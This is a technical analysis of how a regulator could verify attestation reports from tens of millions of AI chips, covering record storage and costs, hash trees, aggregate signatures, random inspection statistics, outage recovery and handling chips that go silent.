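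However, the controller also knows the key, so it could have made up any record itself. That would weaken a regulator's evidence in a dispute with a chip's owner. Das and colleagues address this with a second code, made with a key that only the device knows. The device reveals that key after the controller has signed the summary, when it is too late to change the record. An outsider can then confirm where the record came from. The test used small Raspberry Pi computers, so GPUs would need their own trials. These short records would be better suited to the frequent messages between full attestations than to the attestations themselves.

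### What to keep

Keeping every report in full preserves the most evidence. If somebody later finds a bug in the verifier, the regulator can recheck the old reports with corrected software. However, the archive would grow by 3.5 PB a year, and if it were stolen, its record of every chip's firmware version would help an attacker find machines that lack security updates.

The regulator could instead keep a 100-byte record of each verdict, which comes to 35 TB a year. One possible layout has 8 bytes each for the chip's number, the time and a sequence number, 16 for the results and policy version, and 48 for a hash of the full report, leaving 12 bytes spare. The 83-byte record in AMORT-V1 has similar contents, so the size is realistic. The results must be in a compact form. Nvidia's own verdict wouldn't fit, because its field names alone would exceed 100 bytes.

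A hash can show that a report is the one the verifier checked, but nobody can reconstruct the report from it. The regulator could require owners to keep the full reports and produce them on request. A year of hourly reports takes 88 MB per chip, so the burden would be small. An owner with something to hide might claim to have lost the files, so the rules would have to treat lost files as a violation.

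As a compromise, the regulator could keep the 100-byte records for every chip and full reports only for failures and a random sample. If one report in a thousand fails and the regulator samples 1%, the full reports take 39 TB a year and the total is 74 TB. Owners are most likely to dispute failures, and engineers could use the sample to test new versions of the verifier on real data.

Between restarts, an hourly report mostly repeats the previous one, so the verifier could save much of the storage space by keeping the repeated measurements and certificates once and adding only the nonces, the signature and a pointer for each report. At about 250 bytes per report, a full year would take 88 TB, and the regulator could still rebuild each report exactly and recheck its signature. The saving shrinks with post-quantum signatures, which don't repeat and barely compress. With ML-DSA-87, each stored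 report would take about 4.8 kB and the year 1.7 PB.

### Making stored records tamper-evident

An owner accused of a violation might claim that the regulator had altered its records, and an intruder or a bribed employee might actually do so. The kind of hash tree that can batch verdicts for signing also makes such changes detectable. For four records with hashes h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, the rest of the tree is:

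- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)
- h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

Changing record 3 changes h₃, then h₃₄, then the root. If outsiders already have a signed copy of the root, they can see that the records no longer match it. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the regulator supplies the record with h₄ and h₁₂, and anyone can recompute the root.

The same method works for a whole day of reports. A tree with 960 million records has 30 levels, so a proof needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. The regulator would sign one root a day and include the previous day's root in it, so that nobody could replace an old day's records without changing every later root. Storing all the hashes above the records would add 11 TB a year, but the verifier can keep only the upper levels and recompute the rest as needed.

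The tree also protects owners. If the regulator returns a proof with each verdict, an owner can later show that a chip reported on time. Hourly proofs would have to come from smaller trees, which the daily tree could combine.

A dishonest regulator could still show different trees to different people. Owners and auditors can detect this by comparing the roots they receive. Das and colleagues ran 200 trials in which the controller signed two conflicting summaries for the same position, and comparing them exposed the conflict every time. They also found a weakness in an earlier version of their design, which recorded only the range of sequence numbers for each device. A controller could replace one device's report with another record, and the totals would still look correct. The final version adds a separate root for each device's reports, so a device that has kept its reports can detect the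 substitution.

Grouping records also reduces the number of writes to permanent storage. On the Raspberry Pi, one guaranteed write took 4.24 milliseconds, longer than 16 ML-DSA-65 signatures. At that speed, writing each second's 11,111 reports one at a time would take 47 seconds. Batches of 4,096 would require fewer than three writes a second. Server drives are faster, but they also benefit from batching.

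Once a quantum computer can forge P-384 signatures, a stored report from 2026 will prove little by itself, because somebody could have forged it later. A root that outsiders received in 2026 would still show that the report existed then, because the hash functions in the tree are much harder for a quantum computer to break.

### What storage costs

Storage prices vary widely, so the estimates below use round rates:

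- $20 per TB a month for a main copy that the regulator can read immediately
- $2 per TB a month for a second copy in an archive at another site
- $20 per TB, paid once, to transfer the second copy

Together, these come to $284 for each TB kept for a year. The table assumes that the regulator deletes records after a year and that the store is already full.

| Retention rule | Data held, hourly reports | Yearly cost, hourly reports | Yearly cost, one-minute reports |
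|---|---|---|---|
| Every report in full | 3,504 TB | $1.0 million | $60 million |
| Every report, with repeated parts stored once | 88 TB | $25,000 | $1.5 million |
| 100-byte records, plus full failures and a 1% sample | 74 TB | $21,000 | $1.3 million |
| 100-byte records only | 35 TB | $10,000 | $600,000 |

Keeping everything in full would cost about $1 million a year, roughly seven times the most generous estimate for the verifier's computing ($146,000 a year before redundancy). If the chips also sent complete ML-DSA-87 chains every hour, the cost would rise to $5 million a year, which is still only about 13 cents per chip. With one-minute reports, storage would cost $60 million, more than any of the computing estimates.

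Investigations may reach back several years, so a regulator would probably want to keep records for longer. Storing five years of data would cost $4.7 million a year with full retention or $47,000 with 100-byte records. The regulator could save money by moving older data entirely to the archive, where both copies would cost $2 per TB a month.

Retrieving data for a narrow investigation costs little. Suppose reading from the archive and transferring the data out costs $100 per TB. A year of full reports from a site with 100,000 chips takes up 8.8 TB, so retrieving it would cost $880 and take about two hours over a 10 Gbit/s link, plus any delay at the archive. The verifier stores reports in the order they arrive, so it needs an index by chip and site to avoid searching the whole fleet's data.

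Rechecking the entire fleet would be a bigger job. Moving 3.5 PB out of the archive would cost $350,000 and take 32 days over the same link. Running the corrected verifier where the main copy is stored would make more sense because it would avoid the transfer.

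## Combining reports and checking a sample

A regulator can reduce its load by having a machine at each rack or site check the chips there and send one result, or by checking only a random sample of chips. Neither is necessary in the reference case, where about ten processor cores and a 10 Gbit/s connection are enough. Combining reports matters more if chips report every minute, and sampling if inspectors have to examine chips in person.

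### Checking chips on site

A local verifier collects the reports from a group of chips, checks them and sends the regulator one signed result. A larger group means fewer results for the regulator, but also more chips that one dishonest verifier can vouch for. With 40 million chips reporting hourly, the options look like this:

| Group | Chips per local verifier | Local verifiers | Results per second |
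|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 8 | 5 million | 1,389 |
| Rack | 72 | 556,000 | 154 |
| Large site | 100,000 | 400 | 0.1 |

If the chips reported every minute, the racks would send 9,259 results a second, fewer than the regulator receives from hourly reports without combining.

For hourly reports, the savings are tiny. The regulator would no longer check most signatures, but it would still update a record for each chip, and that update takes 400 of the 885 microseconds budgeted per report. The total would fall from about ten cores to five, saving roughly $4,600 a year. Putting a sealed verification device in every rack would cost $56 million, assuming $100 per device.

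Local verifiers could instead run on processors already in the racks. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that does this. Nvidia's software checks the GPUs from inside a protected virtual machine, and the server's Intel processor signs a report containing the result. Each machine repeats the process about every 72 minutes. Anyone who checks only the processor's signature is trusting the code in the virtual machine to have checked the GPUs properly.

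That trust is a problem for a regulator, because the chips' owner also has physical control of the processor. An owner who extracted a rack verifier's key could fake results for 72 GPUs instead of one. The regulator would also have to fix any bug in the verifier's code in 556,000 places.

Other systems combine the evidence but leave the checking to a remote service. In *C8s* (2026), a server's combined report includes the GPU's evidence, and a separate service verifies it along with the processor's measurements. At Google, a controller on each machine passes along requests and signed responses, but the remote verifier checks every signature itself, so it doesn't have to trust the controller. A regulator that did this would still check 11,111 report signatures a second. The savings would come mainly from opening fewer connections, and using one per rack would cut the computing per report by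 about 5%.

Researchers have studied combined reports mostly for networks of small, cheap devices. Sfyrakis and Gross (2020), in *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures*, describe protocols that arrange devices in a tree. Each device checks those below it and passes a combined report upward. According to *SEDAT* (2021), the first such protocol for large networks let a central verifier assess a million devices in seconds.

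*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 protocols for attesting a group of devices together. Some return only a yes or no for the whole group, while most list the status of each device. A regulator would want the list because, if one chip in a thousand fails, about 7% of 72-chip racks contain a failure, and a yes-or-no result doesn't identify the chip. The list needs only 72 bits per rack.

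The review also describes weaknesses that a chip scheme would need to avoid. In one protocol, all devices share the same two keys, so an attacker who breaks into one can impersonate the rest. Most protocols measure devices at slightly different times, so malware could move from a device that hasn't been measured to one that has, and every device would appear healthy.

### Hash trees and aggregate signatures

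The regulator can also use the hash trees described earlier for stored records to check a local verifier. The verifier hashes its 72 reports into a tree and sends the regulator the signed root. This commits the verifier to the reports' contents but doesn't show that the reports are valid. The regulator then picks one chip at random and asks for its full report and the seven hashes that connect the report to the root.

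Combining reports and checking a sample removes most of the traffic and signature checks. With one full report per rack each hour, the regulator receives about 1.5 MB a second instead of 111 MB. If a local verifier were inventing the reports for one missing chip, each hourly draw would have a 1 in 72 chance of exposing it, and a week of draws would have a 90% chance.

The regulator must choose the chip after it receives the root, or the verifier could prepare a valid report for that chip alone. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order to check whether a scientist really trained a model. The scientist commits to a tree of saved training states, and then another scientist reruns randomly chosen segments.

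Aggregate signatures reduce the cost of checking the signatures themselves. In BLS, the most widely used scheme, chip i has a private key xᵢ and a public key pkᵢ = g^xᵢ, where g is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. It signs a message m by computing σᵢ = H(m)^xᵢ, where H turns the message into a point on a curve. The verifier uses a function called a pairing, written e, which allows the exponent to move from one input to the other:

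e(H(m)^x, g) = e(H(m), g^x)

A valid signature therefore satisfies e(σᵢ, g) = e(H(m), pkᵢ). Anyone can multiply n signatures into one, and the verifier checks the product with the equation given in *One For All* (2025):

e(σ₁ × … × σₙ, g) = e(H(m₁), pk₁) × … × e(H(mₙ), pkₙ)

Verifying n combined signatures takes n + 1 pairings if the messages differ (*Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, 2025). Checking the signatures separately takes 2n, so combining them saves only about half the work. If all the chips sign the same message, the verifier can multiply their public keys together and needs just two pairings.

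Chips with the same model and firmware could sign the same message if they used a shared nonce and left out their serial numbers, since their public keys already identify them. Forty million chips with 500 combinations of model and firmware would then need about 500 checks an hour. The verifier would still have to process the list of chips that signed, and the work of combining their public keys grows with the length of the list, according to *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026).

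The saving shrinks for small groups. *Persistent BitTorrent Trackers* (2025) reports that checking 100 combined BLS signatures took 12.57 milliseconds, compared with about 226 milliseconds to check them one by one. The combined check takes 126 microseconds per signature, only slightly less than the 147 microseconds AWS-LC takes to check an ordinary P-384 signature.

BLS would also make disputes harder to settle. One invalid signature makes the combined signature fail verification, and the verifier generally can't recover the individual signatures from it, so somebody would have to keep the originals. Today's GPUs sign with P-384 and would need new firmware or hardware to use BLS. A quantum computer could break BLS too.

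Hash-based post-quantum signatures have no equivalent shortcut. *QUASI* (2026) explains that combining 100 such signatures means either sending and checking all 100 or creating a SNARK, a short proof that somebody has checked them correctly. A SNARK would let a regulator accept a rack's result without trusting the local verifier, because the verifier couldn't produce a valid proof from invalid signatures. But creating the proof would take the chips' owners far more computing than the regulator would need to check the signatures directly.

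### Recursive attestation

*Using Recursive Attestation to Scale Trust in Modern Heterogeneous Cloud Architectures* (Jing, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) argues that attesting every instance of a cloud service separately doesn't scale. Its example is a medical app that sends CT scans to another company's GPU service and stores data with a third company. The app's owner would need approved measurements for every combination of hardware and software those services might use, and some of the services rely on others that the owner can't see. Cloud companies also start and stop instances automatically, and even a different memory size can change an instance's measurements.

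The design separates checking the machines from checking the services. A trusted program called the infrastructure agent attests each machine against a general policy and gives approved machines a secret key. Customers attest the infrastructure agent once, then encrypt their software requests so that only approved machines can read them. A program on the machine starts the requested software and hashes selected parts of the request, so equivalent copies of a service have the same identity on any machine. Each service recursively checks the identity of any other service it uses.

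The researchers tested a prototype on two servers. Attestation raised the median time to start an application from 17.7 to 18.0 milliseconds, and the increase stayed below 3% even for the slowest starts. Connecting to a service took 63 to 141 microseconds with attestation, compared with 45 to 55 without it. These results cover the identity checks made when software starts or connects, but they don't show how well one infrastructure agent would handle thousands of machines.

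Most of the argument doesn't apply to a regulator checking AI chips. The fleet has few chip models, and the number of reference values stays manageable if the verifier checks each component separately. Suppose there are 20 models, each with ten driver versions and ten firmware versions. A single hash for each combination would require 2,000 approved values, but separate files for drivers and firmware, which Nvidia provides, would require only 400.

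Chips also stay in service for years. Adding 14 million a year means enrolling about one every two seconds. A shared identity would even be a disadvantage, because the regulator needs to know which chip has gone missing.

The argument is more persuasive if the regulator also wants to verify training software, which changes often and runs on different machines from day to day. An infrastructure agent could then confirm that approved software was running, so the regulator wouldn't have to track every copy. However, Jing and colleagues exclude physical tampering from their threat model, and a regulator can't exclude it.

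### The mathematics of random checks

Suppose a fraction f of a site's chips violate a rule and the regulator checks n of them at random. Each check misses the violators with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips violate the rule, 299 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one violator. The size of the site hardly matters unless the regulator checks a large share of its chips. The last column gives the smaller number of checks needed at a site with 100,000 chips if the regulator never checks the same chip twice.

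| Chips in violation | Share of the site | Checks for 95%, by the formula | Checks for 95%, without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 299 | 298 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 29,956 | 25,886 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 299,572 | 95,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues tested the same formula on fabricated training runs. With ten random segments checked per run, the formula predicts that at most 35% of runs would pass if a tenth of each run was fabricated, and at most 3% if three-tenths was. The measured rates were 31% to 49% and 2% to 4%, depending on model type. One run passed even though the sample included a partly fabricated segment, because the tolerance for differences was too loose.

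The formula assumes that a check always detects a violation. If checks detect only half of violations, the regulator has to replace f with f/2, and the 1% case needs 598 checks.

Sampling isn't worthwhile for remote reports. Checking 299 chips a day at each of 400 large sites would produce 1.4 reports a second, compared with 463 if all 40 million chips reported daily. But one core can verify all 463, at a millisecond each, so sampling would save less than $1,000 a year. Sampling is more useful for in-person inspections, where each check takes an inspector's time.

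### Diverted chips and predictable samples

Random sampling is a poor way to find one diverted chip. At a site with 100,000 chips, a random sample of 299 has a 0.3% chance of including it. Even if the regulator drew a new sample every day, it would have only a two-in-three chance of finding the chip within a year. If every chip reported daily, the regulator would notice the missing chip the next day.

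Larger diversions are easier to catch. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably be enough because a data center for frontier training needs so many chips. That's reasonable if the concern is one large secret cluster built with registered chips, but it doesn't help an export agency that wants to account for every chip.

A sample drawn from a registry can't include unregistered chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore also proposes random inspections of data centers and chip factories to look for unregistered clusters and production.

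Sampling also fails if the operator can predict which chips the regulator will check, or when. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a scientist who knows the total number of checks and sees each one happen can safely cheat after the last one. A company that knew it would receive exactly four inspections a year could do the same after the fourth. The regulator can prevent this by deciding at random each week whether to inspect, regardless of how many visits it has already made.

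An operator can also stage the site for inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that nonworking replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers already smuggled to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The paper recommends checking that the equipment works, and suggests attesting a chip while it's switched on as stronger confirmation than a serial number.

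They also propose asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours, to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The short deadline would make it hard to retrieve a chip from another country. They expect these requests to add little to normal maintenance, citing a computing center that replaced about 0.45% of its GPUs a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year. Requesting the 299 chips needed for 95% confidence would increase removals by two-thirds, so doing this at every site would be more disruptive than they suggest. Smaller samples or a focus on high-risk countries would reduce the burden.

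### Shavit's scheme for undeclared training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using random inspections to find large training runs that break agreed rules. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. The scheme has three steps:

1. At random times, about once every ten days, each chip's firmware copies the part of the model in its memory and records a hash of it.
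2. Inspectors examine randomly chosen chips. They confirm the serial number, read the recorded hashes and look for tampering.
3. The owner supplies a record of the training that produced each copy, and the inspectors verify it without seeing the owner's confidential data.

Shavit wants inspectors to examine the chips physically because most hardware attacks on remote attestation damage the chip in ways an inspector could detect. The regulator needs to catch only one chip from each illegal run.

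The number of inspections comes from the same formula, with f replaced by the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence. A run of H operations lasting T days needs H ÷ (aT) chips, where a is the number of operations a chip performs per day. If the world has C chips and each records r copies a day, the chance that one inspection finds evidence is:

q = H ÷ (aTC) × (1 − e^(−rT))

To catch the run with probability p, inspectors must check ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q) chips in each period of T days. Shavit considered a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Completing 10^25 operations in 30 days would take about 1,300 of these chips, or 0.013% of the total. Catching the run with 90% probability would require about 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per person a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency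 had in 2021.

Applying the formula to 40 million chips with the speed of an H100 gives:

| Size of the run | Chips needed for 30 days | Inspections per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 3,900 | 306,000 | 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 39,000 | 31,000 | 31 |
| 10^27 operations | 390,000 | 3,000 | 3 |

These figures assume that chips run at full speed. At the 40% efficiency used earlier, a run needs 2.5 times as many chips, so the regulator needs only 40% as many inspections. Faster chips increase the number of inspections needed, because the same run uses fewer chips.

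Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer would raise a violator's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%, because each chip would face more rounds of inspection. The calculation only covers runs at least twice the limit, because a copy saved before the run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation. A regulator can correct for this by using half the limit in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

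Several owners could also share a run so that each contributes only a few chips. To address this, Shavit proposes sampling the world's chips as one fleet, which is why the table uses all 40 million. For a single owner with 100,000 H100s, catching a run of about 10^25 operations would take only 771 inspections a year.

The main limitation is small training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms and training spread across several sites could make it hard to exempt even data centers with a few hundred chips. Lowering the limit tenfold requires about ten times as many inspections. The scheme also depends on firmware that records the copies, and Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the needed security features.

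Recent work suggests monitoring electricity instead of opening servers. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a sensor around a power cable to detect training on a GPU that was supposed to be only answering users' requests. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It could miss hidden training if the operator had also been training a model during the recording used to set up the monitor.

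*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that most disguised training runs could be detected within a day using a power meter. With the best disguise, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but training an equally good model took 93% more computing.

False alarms could be a serious problem if every GPU were monitored. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on 40 million GPUs would send the regulator about 4.5 million false alarms an hour. It would be more practical to put sensors on a random sample of servers and have inspectors visit only after repeated alarms.

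## Surges, outages and chips that fall silent

The load estimates so far assume that reports arrive evenly and that nearly all of them pass. In practice, reports can arrive in bursts, the verifier can go down, and chips break even when nobody is cheating. Spare computing capacity can handle bursts and outages cheaply. Broken chips cost far more to handle because people must decide whether a chip stopped reporting for an innocent reason.

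### Surges

A careless schedule would cause the largest surge. Programmers often set recurring tasks to run on the hour, and servers' clocks agree closely. If all 40 million chips sent their hourly reports within the first minute, the verifier would receive 666,667 reports a second, the same rate as with one-minute reporting, and then nothing for the next 59 minutes. A verifier with twice the normal capacity would need 30 minutes to process them all, and many reports would have timed out by then.

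Restarting a large site causes a smaller surge. If power returns to a site with a million chips, and all of them restart and report within ten minutes, they add 1,667 reports a second. That is 15% of the reference rate, and two more cores could handle it. If every device in the racks had to report, the site would add about 6,000 reports a second.

A security update could make the whole fleet report again. Operators install updates over days or weeks, so the extra reports would normally be spread out. They would surge if the regulator ordered every chip to report immediately to find out which ones have the vulnerable firmware. If all the chips responded within an hour, the rate would double to 22,222 reports a second. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for websites, has prepared for a similar event.

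### Random delays

If N chips each wait a random time between zero and W seconds before reporting, the verifier receives about N ÷ W reports a second, provided W is longer than the surge would otherwise have lasted.

| Event | Reports | Without delays | Reports per second | Random delay | Reports per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips report on the hour | 40 million | 1 minute | 666,667 | Up to 1 hour | 11,111 |
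| A million-chip site restarts | 1 million | 10 minutes | 1,667 | Up to 1 hour | 278 |
| The fleet reports again after an update | 40 million | 1 hour | 11,111 | Up to 24 hours | 463 |

The last two rows come on top of normal traffic. Some unevenness remains because, by chance, more chips pick some seconds than others, but it is small in a fleet this size. The typical variation is the square root of the average, or about 105 reports a second. The busiest second of a year should be only about 5% above the average.

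Chips could instead use fixed times calculated from their serial numbers. That spreads the load equally well, but an owner could predict when each chip reports. Drawing a new random time each hour avoids this, although a chip's consecutive reports can then be almost two hours apart.

If a chip needs the verifier's approval before it can work, a random wait of up to an hour after a restart leaves it idle for 30 minutes on average. For a million chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, that wastes $1 million of computing to save the regulator two cores. It makes more sense to handle the surge from a site restart without delays and keep them for routine reports and fleet-wide orders.

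One company's surge shouldn't delay everyone else's reports. *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes how Amazon's cloud services limit how fast each customer can send work, allow some bursts, and move any excess to a separate queue. A regulator has an extra reason to do this, because a chip owner with something to hide could benefit from overloading the verifier.

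### Clearing the backlog after an outage

Suppose the verifier normally receives r reports a second, can check c a second, and goes down for a time D. If reports keep arriving, the backlog is r × D. Once the verifier recovers, it still has to check new reports, so only the spare capacity, c − r, reduces the backlog:

time to clear = (r × D) ÷ (c − r)

After a six-hour outage, the reference case has 240 million delayed reports (11,111 per second × 21,600 seconds). If capacity is three times the normal rate, the verifier can clear 22,222 of them a second while keeping up with new reports, and it finishes in three hours. The formula matches the Builders' Library's rule of thumb that recovering from a one-hour outage takes another hour at double capacity.

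| Capacity, as a multiple of the normal rate | Time to check all 240 million | Time to check the latest report from each chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| 3 | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| 6 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 12 minutes |

The three-site design described earlier has six times the minimum capacity with every site running and twice the minimum with only one.

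The times in the table's last column are much shorter because each chip has six reports in the queue, and only the newest is needed to show its current state. A verifier with little spare capacity could even ignore the backlog at first, since every chip's next report is due within an hour. Some Amazon systems similarly process fresh messages first, and some drop old messages that a later full check makes unnecessary.

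A regulator shouldn't discard the older reports. An owner might use an outage to load unapproved firmware for an hour, and only the report from that hour would show it. The 240 million reports take up 2.4 TB, so the verifier can store them and check them over the following days.

A backlog forms only if some servers keep issuing nonces and accepting reports while others are down, because a chip can't produce a valid report without a nonce. Those servers also have to record when each report arrived, so that the verifier doesn't later reject it because its nonce has expired. If the whole service fails, there is no backlog and no signed evidence for those six hours.

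### Retries

Retries can keep a verifier down after the original fault has gone. After an hour's outage, all 40 million chips will have failed to report. If each tries again every ten seconds, the verifier will receive 4 million attempts a second, 360 times the normal rate. Even if eight GPUs shared each connection, setting up the connections would take 200 cores, at the 400 microseconds per connection assumed earlier. That is more than the highest estimate for the whole service in normal operation.

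Adding a queue doesn't help, because a request may time out before the server reaches it. The programming site samwho.dev explains that a server can spend all its time on requests whose senders have given up. Those senders have already sent new requests, so the queue never gets shorter.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure of this kind in Amazon's cloud in October 2025. A physical server there needs a current lease from a management system before it can start new virtual machines for customers, and the system checks on each server every few minutes. The checks depended on a database that became unreachable at 11:48 PM, and leases began to expire. When the database came back at 2:25 AM, so many servers needed new leases that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse." Engineers had no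 established procedure for it. At 4:14 AM they began limiting the incoming work and restarting the management machines to empty their queues, and by 5:28 AM every server had a lease. Recovering the leases took three hours, longer than the database fault.

The usual remedy is for each chip to wait longer after every failure. If the delay starts at one minute and doubles up to a maximum of an hour, a chip makes about ten retries in a six-hour outage instead of 2,160. By the end, each chip is trying once an hour, which is the normal rate. The delays need some randomness, or chips that failed together will retry together. The verifier can also discard requests that have already timed out and tell chips when to try again.

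A verifier outage must not count against the chips' owners. After six hours without a verifier, all 40 million chips would appear to have missed six reports, so the regulator should count only the hours when it could have received reports. Wrong responses are harder to handle than missing ones. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an internal account check if the check didn't respond, but during the same incident the check returned invalid data, which locked out legitimate users.

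### How many honest chips fall silent

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, including 148 from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory. Those two causes account for 220 faults in 884,736 GPU-days, or 0.00025 per GPU per day. At that rate, a fleet of 40 million accelerators would have about 10,000 such faults a day.

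The table in Meta's paper gives the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the 419 interruptions, but 148 is 35% of 419. The listed counts add up to 419 only if 148 is correct, while 30.1% would match a count of 126. Using 126 would lower the estimate to 9,000 chips a day, so the error makes little difference here.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Memory was now the leading cause, and faulty GPU computing had dropped from first to fourth, partly because Meta was isolating faulty GPUs faster. Together, the two causes accounted for 205 of 678 interruptions, or about 0.00009 per GPU per day.

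But counting only GPU faults could badly underestimate how many chips fall silent. Meta's software automatically removes a faulty server, so a bad disk or network card can silence all eight of its GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. If each of those took a whole server offline, about 9,000 servers, with 72,000 chips, would fall silent every day in the reference fleet.

| Source | Assumption | Silent chips per day, fleet of 40 million |
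|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | Only GPU and memory faults, one chip each | 3,500 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Only GPU and memory faults, one chip each | 10,000 |
| IBM's failure rate | 2% to 5% of hardware fails each month | 27,000 to 67,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Every hardware fault silences eight chips | 72,000 |

The IBM figures come from *ReviveMoE* (2026), which adds that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Estimates for very large clusters also vary. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times what their own rate per server implies. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes.

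Some faults that stop a training job wouldn't stop a chip from reporting. *From Detection to Recovery* reproduces failure categories from ByteDance's clusters, where memory errors made up 38.9% of failures and GPUs dropping off their host made up only 2.0%. A GPU with a memory error may still be able to sign, at least after a restart. Ten thousand a day is a reasonable middle estimate, but the true number could easily be several times higher or lower.

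Most of these chips later resume attesting. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a computing center that replaced 0.45% of its GPUs a year. At that rate, a fleet of 40 million would permanently lose about 500 chips a day. Retirements would far outnumber these losses once the fleet had matured. If chips lasted five years, 8 million would leave service each year, or 22,000 a day.

### False alarms from outdated reference values

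A healthy chip can also report on time but fail verification. If its owner installs new firmware before the regulator has the matching reference values, the chip's measurements won't match anything on the approved list. The same happens if the regulator withdraws an old version before everyone has replaced it. Nobody seems to have published a rate for such failures. If they affected one chip in a thousand on a typical day, the reference fleet would produce 40,000 failing chips, four times the number that fall silent. With hourly reports, each of these chips could fail 24 times a day, so the regulator should count chips rather than reports.

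These failures would come in large groups. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad software push can instantly make an entire fleet unsafe. A harmless push with missing reference values would look much the same to the verifier. At a site with 100,000 chips, one update installed before its reference values are available could cause 100,000 failures.

Automatic penalties would be dangerous in that situation. During its 2025 outage, AWS found that faulty health checks were repeatedly removing working equipment from service and restoring it. Engineers switched off the automatic removal, and AWS said it would limit how much capacity the system could remove in future. A regulator could adopt a similar limit, so that if more than, say, 0.1% of the fleet newly fails within an hour, the verifier stops issuing penalties and alerts an engineer.

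### Reducing the queue

Together, the silent and failing chips would raise 50,000 alerts a day. A regulator couldn't treat each one as seriously as a cloud company treats a failed server. When an Azure server fails attestation, Microsoft cuts off its communications and investigates it in detail before letting it return. If that took four hours of staff time per alert, 50,000 alerts would keep 25,000 people busy every day.

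Simple rules could eliminate most of the work. The effects in this table are assumptions.

| Rule | Silent cases left per day | Failing cases left per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Group failures by site and firmware version, averaging 1,000 chips | 10,000 | 40 |
| Wait a day, in which 80% of silent chips return | 2,000 | 40 |
| Match silent chips to owners' repair notices, which explain 90% | 200 | 40 |
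| Group silent chips by server, averaging two per case | 100 | 40 |

There is some evidence that owners could explain most silences quickly. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. In the Llama 3 job, Meta's staff had to make significant interventions only three times in 54 days, and automation handled the other problems. But the regulator would have much less information than Meta did, because a missing report doesn't indicate why a chip went silent.

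Grouping by server also helps with repeated faults. *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on simulating cluster failures, cites earlier work showing that a small proportion of servers cause most systematic failures. At Meta, 37 interruptions from corrupted data or other numerical errors came from seven servers.

Repair notices are the weak point, because a smuggler could report stolen chips as broken if the regulator accepts that explanation. Statistics offer some protection. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a site with 100,000 chips should expect about 750 chips to fall silent each month, with a typical variation of 27, so 300 more diverted in one month would stand out clearly. But the owner could blame the excess on unreliable hardware, and published failure rates differ by a factor of 20.

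The number of chips that never return is a better signal. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, the site would lose about 38 a month, so 300 more would be hard to explain. The regulator could require the manufacturer to confirm that it received each broken chip. A dead chip can't sign anything, so the manufacturer would have to examine it to rule out a dummy with a copied serial number. A working chip that is being retired can prove its identity by signing one last report at the recycler.

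### Staff and inspectors

The US Bureau of Industry and Security is the closest thing to an existing regulator for this job, although it covers exports rather than every chip worldwide. Its enforcement unit has 299 positions and a $122 million budget, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* by the bureau's head, Kessler (2026).

If an analyst can resolve ten cases a day, the remaining 140 would require 14 analysts on duty every day of the year. Covering those shifts would take about 23 employees, or 8% of the unit. At the unit's average budget of $408,000 per position, they would cost $9.4 million a year, about 64 times the highest estimate of computing costs for the reference case before redundancy. Without any rules, 50,000 alerts would require about 8,300 employees.

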